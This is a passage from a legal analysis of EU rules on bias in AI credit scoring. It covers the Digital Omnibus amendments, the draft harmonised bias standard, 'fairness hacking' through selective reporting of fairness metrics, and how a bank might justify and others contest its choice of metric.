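The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules took effect. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems such as credit scores, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not prevent discrimination claims, because the equality directives already apply.

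The Omnibus also changed the rules on sensitive data. A bank can't compare its approval rates by ethnic origin unless it knows or estimates who belongs to each group, and data protection law generally prohibits using such information. This prohibition doesn't cover sex or age. The Act already made an exception for bias checks on high-risk systems, and the new Article 4a widens it.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception now also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems.

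Article 4a should therefore help the bank measure the gap under Policy 1. It probably doesn't permit Policy 2 if the groups differ in ethnic origin, because the bank would need to know every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used the policy, which goes well beyond a temporary check. Policy 2 also risks being direct discrimination.

The phrase "strictly necessary" is difficult to turn into a technical rule. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport explains that the experts drafting European standards did not try to standardise the original exception because it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked earlier examples and specific expertise. Davenport, who convenes the group working on the data and bias standards, asked how anyone would standardise "strictly necessary". A formula for the whole necessity test would be much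 harder to write.

### The draft European standard on bias

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A company that follows a finished "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that this leaves difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They see a risk that the standards will be either too vague to help or too prescriptive for the many uses of AI. A standard that required equal true positive rates everywhere would be of little use for Facebook's job advertisements, where there is no record of who would have been good at the job. If a standard only listed the available metrics, the bank would still have to choose among them.

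The standard on bias, provisionally numbered prEN 18283, was still a draft in November 2026. CEN and CENELEC had wanted the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

Experts then reviewed the bias draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) says they aimed to send the draft to the Commission by 15 June, before a public consultation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists an English draft dated November 2026.

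The quality management standard EN 18286 gives an idea of how long the remaining steps could take. Its consultation closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that the EU's Official Journal had published a reference to the final version, making it the first harmonised standard under the Act. If the bias standard also needs nearly nine months after its consultation, it may arrive only shortly before the bank's new duties begin in December 2027.

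According to DIN, the draft sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers both bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design, so it is broader than Article 10, which focuses on data. However, Meding doubts that a standard can necessarily go beyond what the Act requires.

The scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act. This wording could give the bank a lot of influence over the result. If its specification requires equal repayment rates for borrowers in both groups, Policy 1 meets it, and the bank might argue that the 15-point gap in true positive rates is not "unwanted" bias. The reference to the AI Act should limit this argument, because a provider must still look for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination.

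An existing technical report from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) doesn't settle the choice either. It has separate sections on equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates), followed by one on "other metrics". CEN and CENELEC adopted the report in 2023.

Even if a standard chose a metric, it would not bind a court in a discrimination case, because the presumption covers only compliance with the AI Act. The bank could follow the standard and still have to justify its lending policy under the equality directives.

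People outside the committees also have difficulty following the drafting because, according to ETUC, confidentiality rules cover every unfinished standard. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to address the lack of transparency. Her office had opened an inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation.

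### Fairness hacking

If neither the Act nor a standard fixes the metric, a company can calculate several and publish the one that makes its system look best. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". It resembles the "fairness shopping" that worries Hinsch, except that the company does not have to change its system.

The bank could promote Policy 1 using only the first three rows of this table:

| | Group A | Group B |
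|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| High-band applicants approved | 100% | 100% |
| Applicants with permanent contracts approved | 92% | 92% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 90% | 75% |
| All applicants approved | 80% | 50% |

Every figure is correct. A reader who saw only the first three rows would think the bank treated the groups identically.

A lender can also hide a gap by merging categories. Suppose it refuses 20 per cent of each group. It offers 70 per cent of group A its standard interest rate and 10 per cent a higher one, but offers each rate to 40 per cent of group B. If the lender reports only approvals and refusals, it satisfies demographic parity. Grazioso and colleagues warn about this loss of information when auditors reduce several possible outcomes to two. They also discuss "fairness gerrymandering", where a system looks fair for women and for Black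 people separately, but not for Black women.

### Whether a written justification would help

Before it launches the system, the bank could be required to explain its choice of metric in the order of the legal test. It would have to report the disadvantage, state its aim, show that the score works, compare alternatives and weigh the remaining harm before naming a metric.

This order would make the crudest fairness hacking harder. The bank couldn't leave out the 30-point gap in approval rates, because it has to justify that gap. It would also have to explain why it had compared only people with permanent contracts. If it wrote down its metric before seeing the test results, it couldn't switch to one that made its system look fairer without leaving a record.

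But the bank could still start from the metric it wanted and word its aim to match, because giving reasons in the right order doesn't ensure that an opponent will test them.

The bank may also be reluctant to write an honest account. If it records that it rejected a fairer policy because of cost, a claimant could use that record as evidence against it.

#### Danfoss and the cost of secrecy

The burden of proof rules still give companies some reason to keep a record. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union challenged an employer that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how the employer had calculated their supplements. Among 157 workers, men earned on average 6.85 per cent more than women.

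The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman only needs to show that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. She doesn't have to identify which supplement caused the gap, which the employer's secrecy would have made impossible. The employer must then prove that the system does not discriminate.

A credit score built from hundreds of inputs presents a similar problem. If a court applied *Danfoss* to lending, a claimant from group B could rely on the gap in overall approval rates without identifying which input caused it. A bank that could not explain its score would then struggle to justify the gap, so opacity would hurt the bank more than the claimant.

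The claimant would still need those approval rates. The union in *Danfoss* had wage figures for 157 people, but someone who applies for a loan online usually knows only their own result.

### What the bank would write

Suppose the bank wants to use the rent records, and therefore approves the high band and the reliable rent payers in the middle band. Its written justification could contain the following:

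1. Disadvantage: the bank would approve 88 per cent of group A and 65 per cent of group B. It also reports true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values for both groups, and repeats the figures for women and men within each group.
2. Aim: the bank wants to avoid loans on which it expects to lose money. It attaches the accounts showing that a repaid loan earns 100 and a default costs 400, and a dated decision by its managers.
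3. Suitability: the bank explains why it uses repayment as the label and whether its past interest rates distorted the records. It compares the score with a simpler rule and describes how it will test the estimates for refused applicants, for instance by lending to a small random sample.
4. Necessity: Policy 1 would earn 65,000 and refuse 230 people who would repay. The new policy would earn 76,500, before the cost of the records, and refuse 23. Raising group B's approval rate to 88 per cent would turn the profit into a loss of 8,000, and giving the groups different cut-offs might be direct discrimination. The bank also lists the other data and models it tried.
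5. Proportionality in the narrow sense: of the 23 creditworthy people whom the bank would still refuse, 15 are in group B and 8 in group A. The bank explains what a refusal costs them, whether they can borrow elsewhere and how they can ask for a review.
6. Metric: the bank will monitor equal opportunity, because wrongly refusing creditworthy people is the main harm left. It expects a gap of 1.5 points and will review the policy if the gap exceeds 3. It also states how many cases it needs before it treats a change as more than chance.

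A critic could use the first five entries to, for example, challenge the cost of a default, propose another source of data or point out that people who live with relatives have no rent records. Wachter and colleagues' checklist could help with the third entry, because developers who follow it assume historical inequality unless they can show otherwise.

The sixth entry is weaker. The bank could have named predictive parity instead, arguing that its aim concerns loans that lose money, and the same policy satisfies that metric exactly. The choice would matter if a recession or a new model later meant that the policy could no longer satisfy both metrics. The first five entries also give no reason for setting the limit at 3 points rather than 2 or 5.

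### Who could contest it

Affected people could comment before launch if the bank invited them. ETUC's newsletter mentions an impact assessment guide by Denmark's human rights institute and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The guide recommends involving people the system may affect, or others who can speak for them. Amsterdam's Participation Council shows that such people may object to the whole system rather than to its metric.

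An applicant who is refused can use data protection law to ask how the bank reached its decision. Grazioso and colleagues cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, with enough detail for the person to contest the decision. Such an explanation would help someone whose rent record was wrong, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that the bank approves fewer people from group B.

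Equality bodies are better placed to examine group figures. Article 77 of the AI Act gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documents kept under the Act. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) is a guide for these bodies, published by their European network, Equinet. The bank's justification would be most useful if an equality body could read it, rerun the figures and suggest an alternative the bank had missed.

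A claimant who goes to court also depends on national law. Germany is reforming its 20-year-old General Equal Treatment Act. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, gave the draft its first reading in June 2026, and its legal affairs committee held a hearing on 5 October. Von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, says that the reform only partly achieves its aims of improving protection and enforcement and clarifying disputed points.

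In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticise the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. They describe a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its identity check failed to recognise him.

German discrimination law still covers algorithms despite the omission, since a neutral "criterion or practice" can be a line of code. But the general wording doesn't require a bank to give a refused applicant the approval rates for each group, or to record why it chose its metric. The German parliament could add both duties while the reform is still a draft.
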